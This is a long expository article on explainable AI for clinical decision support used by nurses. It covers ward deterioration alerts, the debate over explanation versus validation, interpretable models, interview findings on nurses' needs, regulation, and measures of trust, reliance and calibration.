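# Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support: Case-Based Reasoning and Nurses' Trust

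## Clinical decision support and the case for explaining it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals use it to flag possible sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), predict who will develop bedsores, and identify general-ward patients whose condition is about to worsen. Early systems applied rules that experts wrote. Most current ones use machine learning, which fits a statistical model to the records of past patients so that the hospital can apply it to new ones. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complicated for anyone to follow, so researchers call them black boxes. Explainable AI is research that tries to make their output understandable to the people who have to act on it.

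On hospital wards, the people using decision support are often nurses, but there is little research on them. Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, searched for studies of AI in nurses' hospital decisions and included thirteen, six of which were reviews of other work. They list poor interpretability among the barriers to adoption. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed eleven Dutch clinicians with medical degrees about explanations. Much of the argument about explanation focuses on physicians, and some of it applies poorly to nurses.

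### From the record to a number on the screen

A deterioration model for a general ward uses data from the electronic health record: age, type of operation, vital signs, laboratory results, and sometimes medication and the text of notes. To build it, developers mark which patients in past admissions deteriorated, which usually means that they died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care unexpectedly. They then fit the model so that its estimates match those outcomes as closely as possible. On the ward, the software recalculates the estimate when new measurements come in. The nurse sees a percentage, a colour or, once the estimate passes a threshold the hospital has set, an alert.

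The example from here on is an invented patient, a 72-year-old man who had surgery two days ago. His respiratory rate is 24 breaths a minute, his systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) is 104 and his heart rate is 108. The model estimates his risk of deteriorating within 24 hours at 18%, four and a half times the ward average of 4%, and a nurse would be right to take notice. But if the model's percentages are accurate for this ward, about 82 of every 100 patients with the same estimate will not deteriorate in that time, and the estimate doesn't show whether he is one of them.

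His nurse may know something that bears on it. He may have just walked back from the bathroom in pain, which could explain his breathing and pulse. Or he may be grey and slow to answer, and nobody has written that down. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that the models work mostly from the record, and that much of what clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers a question, never gets into it.

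### What a nurse can do with the advice

Nurses see a patient repeatedly throughout a shift, while physicians come on rounds or when called. After an alert, a nurse can repeat the measurements, check on the patient more often, take the steps that a hospital protocol allows, and escalate by calling a senior nurse, a physician or the rapid-response team. Nurses have limited authority to order new treatments themselves, though the rules vary by country and grade of nurse. The software therefore usually supports a decision about whether to call. Whoever answers will want to know the reason, and a figure from the software, such as 18%, is a poor explanation on its own.

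Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, told Scientific American about a sepsis alert that conflicted with what he saw at the bedside. The alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid could end up in her lungs. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. A list of the inputs behind the alert might have shown whether kidney failure was among them, but Hart would still have needed the physician to change the order.

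Checking alerts also takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates in the same article that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false, and hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one. At UC Davis Health, nurses worked for about a year with a sensor worn on the chest. One nurse complained that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without specifics. The hospital dropped the sensor, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitoring.

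### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is information shown with a model's output to tell the user why the model gave it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation, made afterwards, for a model whose workings nobody can read. An inherently interpretable model does not need one, because a person can follow its actual computation. Other writers call this a glass-box, white-box or ad-hoc explainable model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed. A post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but still unfaithful.

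Four kinds come up again and again. The right-hand column shows what each might look like for the invented patient, with equally invented wording.

| Kind | What it gives the nurse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each input's share of the prediction | "Respiratory rate raised the estimate most, then heart rate." |
| Counterfactual | The smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output | "With a respiratory rate of 18 there would have been no alert." |
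| Case-based | Past cases that resemble the present one | "These earlier patients had similar readings. This is what happened to each." |
| Free text | Reasons in ordinary sentences | "Fast breathing and a fast pulse two days after surgery can be early signs of infection." |

Case-based explanation takes its name from case-based reasoning, which solves a new case by retrieving similar past cases and reusing what people know about them. A display may show similar patients beside an estimate even when a quite different kind of model produced it, and the cases are then a post-hoc explanation. Some models do compare each new case with prototypes, which are training examples, or parts of them, that the model has learned to use for comparison.

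Trust is an attitude, the user's belief that the system will help in an uncertain situation, whereas reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the advice changes the user's decision. A nurse may distrust an alert but follow it because the protocol requires it. Reliance is appropriate when nurses follow advice that is better than their own judgement and don't follow advice that is worse. Following the worse advice is over-reliance, also called automation bias. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability, so more trust is an improvement only where the system's reliability justifies it. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an explanation may persuade users while offering little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

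### The case for giving reasons

Holm (2023) names the two main positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. The Explanation View is that a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she can get an explanation of why the model produced it. The Validation View is that it is enough for the system to have passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices.

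Holm defends the Explanation View, mainly by appealing to the ideal of shared decision-making, in which patient and clinician reach a decision together. He borrows a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right but not why it ranks this operation first, so she has to weigh the choice without knowing the reason. Holm accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes suffice where no shared decision is at stake. A nurse deciding whether to recheck a man's breathing on a ward is not choosing a treatment with him, so the breast cancer case hardly applies to her.

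Two other arguments concern the nurse more directly. The first is that an explanation lets her check the prediction. If the display attributes most of the invented patient's 18% to a heart rate that came from a loose sensor, she has grounds to discount it that the bare percentage wouldn't give her. The second argument is about responsibility. Röber's interviewees worried about having to take responsibility for a decision even when they trusted the AI enough to use it. Some of the ethicists reviewed in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) go further and argue that when an opaque system leads to harm, neither its developers nor the clinician can fairly be blamed, which leaves no one accountable.

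Kempt and Nagel, two of the opponents in that review, answer that a second human opinion can settle a disagreement between clinician and machine. Nurses already have something similar, since escalation brings in another clinician. Escalation works as a check only if that clinician looks at the patient and not just at the same score.

The European Union's AI Act is closer to the Explanation View. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly and notice when it malfunctions. Freyer and colleagues interpret this as requiring either post-hoc explanations or interpretable models, but the passages they quote don't specify how overseers should be given this ability. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and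 August 2028.

### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take the opposing view in an article whose title refers to the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care. They accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves across many patients, but they object to using one to justify a single output for a single patient. In the passage that Holm quotes, they argue that the justification should come from rigorous validation in many different populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not lose out. A hospital that took this view would have to show the nurse that patients fare better on wards that use the model, but it would not have to explain the 18%.

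The objection to post-hoc explanations starts from medical images. A post-hoc method colours the part of a lung scan that weighed most in the prediction, but does not show what about that part mattered. The clinician most likely assumes it was whatever she would have looked for herself. She then takes the explanation as confirmation of her own opinion, although it provides none. Critics add that the method may produce a rationale with no causal connection to the prediction.

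Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that this objection applies mostly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Entries in a health record have a plain meaning, and a clinician who sees that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction can judge whether that is sensible. This seems right, and a nurse on a ward does know what a respiratory rate of 24 is. But the reply does not address another problem, which is that she cannot tell from the display whether the attribution accurately reflects how the model made its prediction.

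Defenders of validation also point to drugs. Doctors prescribed paracetamol and lithium for decades without fully understanding how they work, because patients demonstrably got better. The philosopher London argued in 2019 that demanding more of software applies a double standard. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, present the main rebuttal, which is that a drug's measured effect is supposed to carry over from the trial to ordinary care, whereas a model can fail when it moves to another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting eye disease surpassed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it received images that were ungradable because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded that this helps the Explanation View, and their doubt is reasonable.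 To judge whether a model suits her patients, a clinician needs to know whom the developers trained and tested it on, which she cannot learn from an explanation of one output.

They also complain that many arguments for explanation treat advice as if it were an automatic decision. The complaint is fair when a physician is free to ignore the advice. It fits Hart's case less well, because a protocol there turned the alert into an order before anyone had examined the patient.

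Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can validate a model thoroughly and also explain it. That is true, but it does not answer the objection that the explanation may do harm. Ethicists remain split. Of the 44 papers in Freyer's review, 27 reject a general requirement of explainability and 17 support one. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. *The ethics of non-explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), an overview for clinical nurses in the British Journal of Nursing, leans towards validation, arguing that nurses can work with unexplained models if hospitals validate the outcomes, share accountability and are open with patients.

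### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects a premise that both camps tend to share, that the model has to be a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. Cinà and colleagues answer that every technology fails sometimes. Most tests that nurses use do too, but their error rates are usually better understood.

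Even an explanation that matches a model's predictions can be wrong about which inputs the model used. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest. Journalists approximated it with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. It may only have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, suppose the model behind the invented patient's 18% responds mainly to how often nurses have been taking his observations, since worried nurses take them more often. A post-hoc explanation could instead name his respiratory rate, which tends to rise with the frequency of observations. His nurse would then mistake her own worry for independent evidence.

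Rudin would have developers build models that people can read from the start. One of her methods searches for the short list of if-then rules that minimises

(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, a further rule gets in only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. Another method produces point scores of the kind that physicians have long drawn up by hand. An invented one for the ward might give a point each for a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 100 and a systolic pressure below 110. The patient scores three. His nurse can see that pain might account for two of the points, and also that the score takes no account of his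 colour or his slow answers. Rudin counts this as a main advantage, since a clinician can hardly add what she knows to an estimate when she cannot see what is already in it. Case-based models qualify too, provided that the comparison with past cases is what actually produces the prediction.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, a description that fits vital signs and laboratory results. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the algorithms differed by at most 1%. She also argues that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. An interpretable model is therefore likely, but not guaranteed, for any given ward.

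One study in Fernandes and colleagues' review seems to contradict Rudin's argument. Kang and colleagues trained a deep learning model on about 198,000 intensive care patients to predict death and tested it on 21,139 others. It reached an AUC of 0.855, against 0.741 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.) The gap is large, but Fernandes and colleagues attribute the simpler model's poor performance to overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data. A carefully built sparse model of the kind Rudin recommends might have done better.

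She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and clinical expertise to build, and that many organisations lack people with the training. Vendors also have little reason to build them, because a three-line rule is hard to sell. She therefore suggests that anyone introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Hospitals can ask their suppliers for that figure even without a law requiring it.

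## Finding out what nurses need from an explanation

Before a hospital chooses an explanation, it has to find out what its nurses would do with one. Developers often skip this step. Röber and colleagues complain that most research on explainable AI lacks input from the people who will use it. A display designed without that input tends to show whatever the explanation method produces.

A nurse who gets an alert about the invented patient, the 72-year-old man with the 18% estimate, may want to check whether the alert is sound, decide what to do next, justify calling a physician, or learn something for the next patient. A chart showing that respiratory rate contributed most could help her spot a faulty measurement. It helps less with deciding what to do next, because it explains the model's estimate and not the man's illness. A rate of 24 would raise the estimate in the same way whether he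 had pain, pneumonia or a clot in his lung.

| Purpose | What to ask the nurses | What the invented patient's nurse might need |
|---|---|---|
| Check the advice | What makes you doubt an alert? Which errors in the record do you keep running into? | The readings behind the 18%, the time of each, and anything missing |
| Decide the next action | What did you do after the last alert? What could you do without a physician's order? | The trend in his readings since the operation, and the hospital's protocol for this level of risk |
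| Justify an escalation | Whom do you call, and what do they ask you? When did someone last decline to come? | Two or three findings that she can give by phone and the physician can confirm at the bedside |
| Learn | What would a new colleague miss here? When would she have time to read about it? | A fuller account to read after the shift, including what happened to him |

Asking nurses about a particular alert is safer than asking what information they would like in general, because it is easy to ask for more information in an interview, but every extra line on the screen takes time to read on the ward. The answers may also show that an explanation cannot serve a particular purpose. At Elven Mitchell's hospital, policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, so an explanation cannot save anyone the trip, though it could suggest what to look at on arrival.

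### What intensive care staff asked for

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven nurses and seven doctors from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. Nine worked with adults and the others with children or newborns. The researchers recruited them through clinical collaborators and personal referrals. None reported having used AI-driven decision support, so they were largely describing what they expected to want. Eleven knew only simpler tools, mostly rule-based scores, and three still charted observations on paper.

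Nurses wanted explanations most when the patient or the decision was complicated. One paediatric nurse said that assigning a patient to a bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations for bed allocation, routine blood tests and pain relief are often unnecessary and should be optional.

The researchers also conclude that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, who would look at them mainly when the software disagreed with their own view. This is plausible, and they cite earlier work by Panigutti and colleagues in which an explanation interface helped novices avoid mistakes. But only two of the 14 participants mentioned experience when discussing the need for explanations, and one was a senior nurse talking about her juniors or trainees in general. Only three participants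 had worked for less than ten years, so a hospital that wants an explanation for newly qualified nurses should interview some of them.

Ten participants asked for information they could act on, particularly trends in vital signs. One senior nurse saw no value in an explanation that cited length of stay, because staff already know that patients who stay longer have more complications. For the invented patient, "Respiratory rate 16 at midnight, 20 at four, 24 now" would suit this group better than "Respiratory rate: 40% of the estimate". Nine wanted the patient's history or other context beyond the vital signs. Six wanted to know how certain the model was or where it might be biased, and seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Each number is how many people mentioned a point at least once, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

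The requests conflict, because history, trends and a measure of certainty do not fit in a short message. Rahman and colleagues recommend a brief explanation with more detail on demand, which seems a sensible compromise. A junior nurse made a request that is harder to meet. She or he wanted to see at the start of the alert that the problem looked like sepsis. A model trained to predict deterioration has not learned to distinguish between causes, so meeting this request may require a different model rather than a better explanation of the existing one.

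Researchers already knew that needs depend on context. Rahman and colleagues point to similar findings in a 2020 study by Barda and colleagues, one of the early attempts to design an explanation display with the staff who would use it. Barda's group took a model that estimated a child's risk of dying in paediatric intensive care, designed several displays of the inputs behind each estimate, and revised them after focus groups with nurses and physicians. The staff found the displays useful for judging a prediction and preferred those that took less effort to read. What they wanted to know varied with their role and their knowledge of predictive models.

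### When two methods explain the same alert differently

The Australian interviews also included a test that earlier studies had mostly left out. Rahman and colleagues showed participants a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's readings will trigger the hospital's early warning score. The screen listed the three inputs that contributed most to each prediction, as calculated by two post-hoc methods. Such methods often disagree because they define an input's contribution differently.

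For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top of its list, while the second left it out. For another patient, both methods included the triggering sign but ranked it differently. The model predicted correctly for both patients.

The disagreement bothered participants very little. Twelve of the 14 treated explanations as a prompt to review the patient and weighed them with everything else they knew. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. Six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. A senior nurse said she or any colleague would have to work out what was wrong with the patient even if the explanation was "not that great".

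This tolerance is less reassuring than it looks, because every prediction was right and participants lost nothing by overlooking a bad explanation. A nurse who uses explanations to check advice needs them most when the alert is wrong. Participants could also see both lists side by side, whereas a nurse on a ward would normally see only one, with no sign that another method would have given a different list.

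Twelve participants said they trusted a list more when it agreed with their own thinking, and a neonatal specialist preferred one method because it fitted what that doctor already believed. But an explanation can fit a clinician's reasoning and still misdescribe the model's, which was the critics' complaint about coloured lung scans. Mismatches could also be a problem. The senior doctor who did not mind two methods disagreeing said that a factor presented out of context could leave a clinician less certain.

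How much the disagreement between methods matters depends on how the nurse uses the explanation. If it only prompts her to check on the hypothetical patient, she will examine him whichever input is listed first. But the choice of method affects his care if she discounts the alert because the top input is a heart rate she distrusts, or if she gives that input to a physician as her reason for calling.

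Her colleagues may also give the explanation more weight than it deserves. A junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white over someone's gut feeling. Only this participant raised the problem, but it matters for escalation, because others could use the software's figures against a nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score.

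### Guidance on what to do with the output

Research with Dutch clinicians helps separate information about a prediction from information about the model. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024. They asked what clinicians should know about a model and showed each participant three ways of documenting one, including a short fact sheet based on the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same interviews to examine how people decide what counts as useful knowledge and who is responsible for it.

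The reanalysis found that clinicians cared more about how to interpret and act on an output than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know the model's limitations, which patients it applied to, and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts put more emphasis on performance measures and technical settings. One said that doctors know a higher AUC is better, but that most of them probably assume the figure holds for every patient, when a model may predict better for some groups than others.

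The first analysis of the same conversations suggests that clinicians want transparency as well as instructions. Mingels and colleagues report that most participants wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the people whose data had trained the model. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered and whom the developers had excluded. Clinicians can use this technical information to decide whether to apply the model at all.

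Developers designed a breast cancer tool to estimate the risk of recurrence in women who had already completed curative treatment. Others used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations, according to Mingels and colleagues. An explanation of which inputs drove each estimate would not necessarily have revealed the mistake, since the tool may have been working as designed.

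Facts about the training population are the same for every alert, so a nurse doesn't need them repeated each time, only a warning when they matter. For instance, if the developers of a sepsis model excluded people on dialysis, the software should display a warning about this for a patient like the woman Adam Hart treated. Participants in the Dutch interviews also wanted specific warnings, as well as layers of detail they could open inside their existing software.

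Some clinicians had found their own way to test a model. One described entering an age of 70 for an unusually vital 80-year-old to see how the predicted response to treatment changed. The reanalysis treats this as a form of practical learning, and it shows which inputs affect the estimate. However, the new estimate is not reliable for the patient, because the model learned from people who really were 70, and a fit 80-year-old may differ from them in ways the record does not capture. A hospital that offers nurses such a what-if tool should label the results as experiments and keep them out of the patient's record.

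None of this is direct evidence about nurses. The eight clinicians worked in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology, all at academic or specialised centres, and many of the decisions they discussed concerned treatment. The two articles draw on the same interviews, so the second cannot independently confirm the first. Their finding about action agrees with what the Australian nurses said, and it probably applies at least as strongly to someone who has to decide within minutes whether to call for help.

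Mingels and colleagues also criticise their own starting assumption that more and better information would lead to safe use. The clinicians mostly felt unable to assess a model themselves and relied on developers and review boards to do it. They also had little guidance on what to do when an output looked wrong, and a better explanation would not give them a person to contact.

### Trust and the freedom to disagree

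Two surveys from 2026 asked larger numbers of nurses about AI at work. Elsevier, a publisher that also sells clinical software, polled 2,757 clinicians, including 692 nurses, in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. According to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, 42% of the nurses considered AI tools trustworthy, 61% wanted them to be transparent, and 65% wanted them to be easy to use and have clear outputs.

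We can learn little from these figures about explanations for ward alerts. "AI tools" here included general chatbots that nurses use for their own education, and only 41% of the nurses used AI for work, so many were rating products they had not used on a ward. A nurse who ticks "transparent" may want to see sources, the model's reasons, or an honest account of its limits. The sample averages fewer than six nurses per country. Elsevier also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its summary, *Clinician of the Future 2026*, recommends AI-enabled decision support directly below the results.

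Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026 and asked more about daily work. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 56% said managers treated its output as objective even when context was missing, and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Two-thirds used predictive risk alerts, so this group is closer to the nurses a hospital would have in mind when buying a deterioration model. The sample is small, so even if Black Book had drawn it at random, the 38% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction. Nurses with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond.

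If the results are even roughly right, explanations have another purpose, because nurses have to justify ignoring an alert as well as acting on one. Suppose the invented patient's nurse finds that he is in pain, treats it, and sees his breathing settle. An explanation showing that the estimate was based on his breathing and pulse would help her record why she did not escalate. It would be of little use if her manager counted the override against her anyway. Interviewers should therefore ask what happened to the last nurse who overrode the software, preferably without a manager present.

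Training also affects what nurses say they need from an explanation. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, from the website Nurse.org, reports a survey in which 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI at work said their employer had not trained them adequately. Some of what nurses ask an explanation to provide may be information they weren't taught when the software was introduced.

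### What the law requires of an explanation

In the European Union, the relevant duties under the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which would normally include software that predicts deterioration. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can disregard or override the output and that they remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

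None of these articles singles out nurses or excludes them. Article 13 covers what the hospital receives, and Article 14 protects a nurse only if the hospital assigns her oversight. A hospital might instead assign it to a physician or a committee, leaving the nurse who answers the alerts with much less protection. She should be among those assigned oversight. A nurse who does not feel safe overriding the software also hardly has the authority that Article 26 describes.

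The duties have been postponed until December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, which include emergency triage, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A ward deterioration model would usually belong to the second group. Until then, the main European law for such software is the Medical Device Regulation. One of the Dutch clinicians complained that this regulation has no clinical validation step. It does require a clinical evaluation, so the complaint suggests that the results are not reaching the people who use the devices.

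In the United States, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that health care professionals, a term broad enough to include nurses, can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised developers seeking to meet this condition to describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. Much of this matches what the Dutch clinicians asked for.

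But the condition determines only whether software is exempt, and does not require every regulated device to come with explanations. The 2022 guidance treated software that raises an alarm for an emergency such as sepsis as a device, partly because a clinician with minutes to act has no time to review the basis of the alarm independently. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. A hospital should ask its supplier whether the product is a regulated device under the revised text. If the supplier claims an exemption, the hospital should have a nurse try to review the basis of a real alert in the time she would have on shift.

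Neither the European nor the American rules prescribe a particular kind of explanation, but the American Nurses Association takes a stricter position. According to HIT Consultant, a trade publication, the association's report on AI states that opaque systems are incompatible with professional accountability and that nurses must understand how outputs are generated. The association also wants nurses to have the final authority in all care decisions. This is a professional standard, not a law. A hospital protocol that turns an alert into an order, as in Hart's case, would conflict with it however well the software explained the alert.

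## Measuring trust, reliance and calibration

Once a hospital knows what its nurses would use an explanation for, and before anyone builds the display, it should decide how to judge whether the explanation works, because the measure affects the design. A team that has to raise nurses' trust has a reason to make the advice look convincing, whereas a team that has to improve their decisions must help them notice when the advice is wrong. Choosing the measure later also lets the team collect several and report whichever one improved.

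Developers usually hope that an explanation will raise trust, that trust will increase reliance, and that reliance will improve decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested this with ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust or reliance. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays to 223 physicians. Annotations on the images hardly changed the physicians' trust in the AI, but non-radiologists diagnosed more accurately with them. This improvement was only just statistically significant, but measuring trust alone would have missed it.

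Trust can also be high for bad reasons. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may trust a system because it agrees with them. Where a protocol requires nurses to follow an alert, their answers to a trust questionnaire are a poor guide to what they will do.

### How far the advice moves an estimate

When a nurse gives a number before and after seeing the model's, researchers can measure her reliance with the weight of advice:

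weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose the invented patient's nurse puts his risk of deteriorating at 10%, then sees the model's estimate of 18% and revises hers to 16%. The weight of advice is (10 − 16) / (10 − 18) = −6 / −8 = 0.75, so she has moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. The result would be 0 if she had stayed at 10% and 1 if she had adopted the model's 18%. A negative value means she moved away from the model's estimate, and a value above 1 means she went past it.

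Weight of advice is unreliable when the nurse's first estimate is close to the model's. If she first says 17% and ends at 19%, her weight of advice is 2, which suggests extreme reliance even though she moved by only two points. If she first says 18%, the same as the model, the calculation divides by zero. Nicolson's group excluded every image for which the clinician's and model's estimates were less than a week apart, because their model gave its answers in two-week intervals. A hospital would need a similar minimum gap for percentages and should set it in advance, since the choice can change the average weight of advice.

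A mean weight of advice of 0.5 could come from nurses who each moved halfway towards the advice, or from a group in which half adopted every estimate and half ignored them all. The second group needs a different remedy. Weight of advice measures behaviour, although many researchers call it a measure of trust, and it doesn't show whether a nurse was right to change an estimate.

### Whether she was right to move

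Nicolson and colleagues count a person as relying on the model if her final estimate is closer to the model's than her first estimate was. They count the model as better than the person if its estimate was closer to the truth than her first estimate.

| | The model was closer to the truth | The model was no closer |
|---|---|---|
| She moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
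| She did not move towards it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

This definition avoids having to decide how close a numerical estimate must be to count as correct, but it ignores how far the sonographer changed her estimate and whether it improved. Suppose she estimates 29 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 32 and settles on 30, which is the true age. Although her final answer is exactly right, she has over-relied by this definition because the model's estimate was further from the true age than her first one.

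A more serious difficulty on a ward is that nobody can observe a patient's true risk, only whether he deteriorates, whereas a fetus has a true age. If the invented patient stays well, the nurse's 10% was closer to the outcome than the model's 18%, so her move to 16% counts as over-reliance. If he deteriorates, the same move counts as appropriate. So if the model's 18% is accurate for patients like him, about 82 of every 100 nurses who made the same move would be classed as over-relying on a model that had estimated the risk correctly. Nicolson and colleagues suggest extending their definitions to models that produce probabilities, but a study that applied them one patient at a time would have this problem.

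One solution is to score nurses' estimates over many patients. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for patients who deteriorate and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. If 18 of 100 patients deteriorate, a nurse who always estimates 10% scores 0.154 and one who always estimates 16% scores 0.148, so the score correctly improves as the estimate moves closer to the observed rate. The other solution is to study what nurses decide, such as whether to call a physician, which is closer to their work.

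### A hundred yes-or-no decisions

For decisions of this kind, over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Suppose nurses consider 100 cases in which the software recommends whether to call a physician, and it is right in 80. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
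| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Agreement with the software, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 82 |

Without explanations, nurses make 72 correct decisions by following right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice. With explanations, they make 76 and 6. Total correct decisions fall from 84 to 82, but agreement with the advice rises by ten, so a supplier who reported only agreement could present this as a success.

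Nurses' accuracy can vary widely even at a fixed level of agreement, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows with a similar calculation. If this software is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, nurses who agree with it in 80 could be right in all 100, if they reject only the wrong recommendations, or in just 60, if they follow all the wrong ones and reject 20 right ones.

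*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists signs of excessive reliance. One is that people accept advice more often than the system is right. The nurses with explanations showed this sign, accepting 90% of recommendations when 80% were right. Another is that people accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The same nurses did not show this sign, because they followed 70% of the wrong recommendations and 95% of the right ones. Researchers who checked only for the second sign would miss the nurses' excessive reliance.

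In this example, with explanations, nurses rejected only four correct recommendations instead of eight, but they followed six more wrong ones. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on the cases. If the four extra correct recommendations they followed were calls for deteriorating patients and the six wrong ones were unnecessary calls, a ward might well prefer the explanations. Researchers should therefore count missed deteriorations and unnecessary calls separately. If they measured only overall accuracy, a nurse who never called anyone would score 96% on ordinary ward patients, of whom 4% deteriorate.

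### Trust questionnaires

Trust is still worth asking about because it may help explain why nurses ignore good advice, but it is hard to find questions that measure it well. Researchers often use scales written for any kind of automation. People rate how much they agree with several statements, and the researchers add up the ratings. The total is meaningful only if the ratings tend to rise and fall together, which Cronbach's alpha measures. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7.

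Jin, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Misfit of a Generic Trust-in-Automation Scale*, gave a well-known trust-in-automation scale to 712 nurses at eight hospitals in Shaanxi, China, where using AI early warning systems was mandatory. Alpha was −0.100 for the trust items and 0.082 for the distrust items. A negative value means that, on average, nurses who scored higher on one item scored slightly lower on the others, so the total had no clear meaning. Answers to the trust items were bunched near the top of the scale. The scale also failed a check of whether it worked the same way for nurses with and without AI training, so a hospital could not use it to tell whether training had changed their trust.

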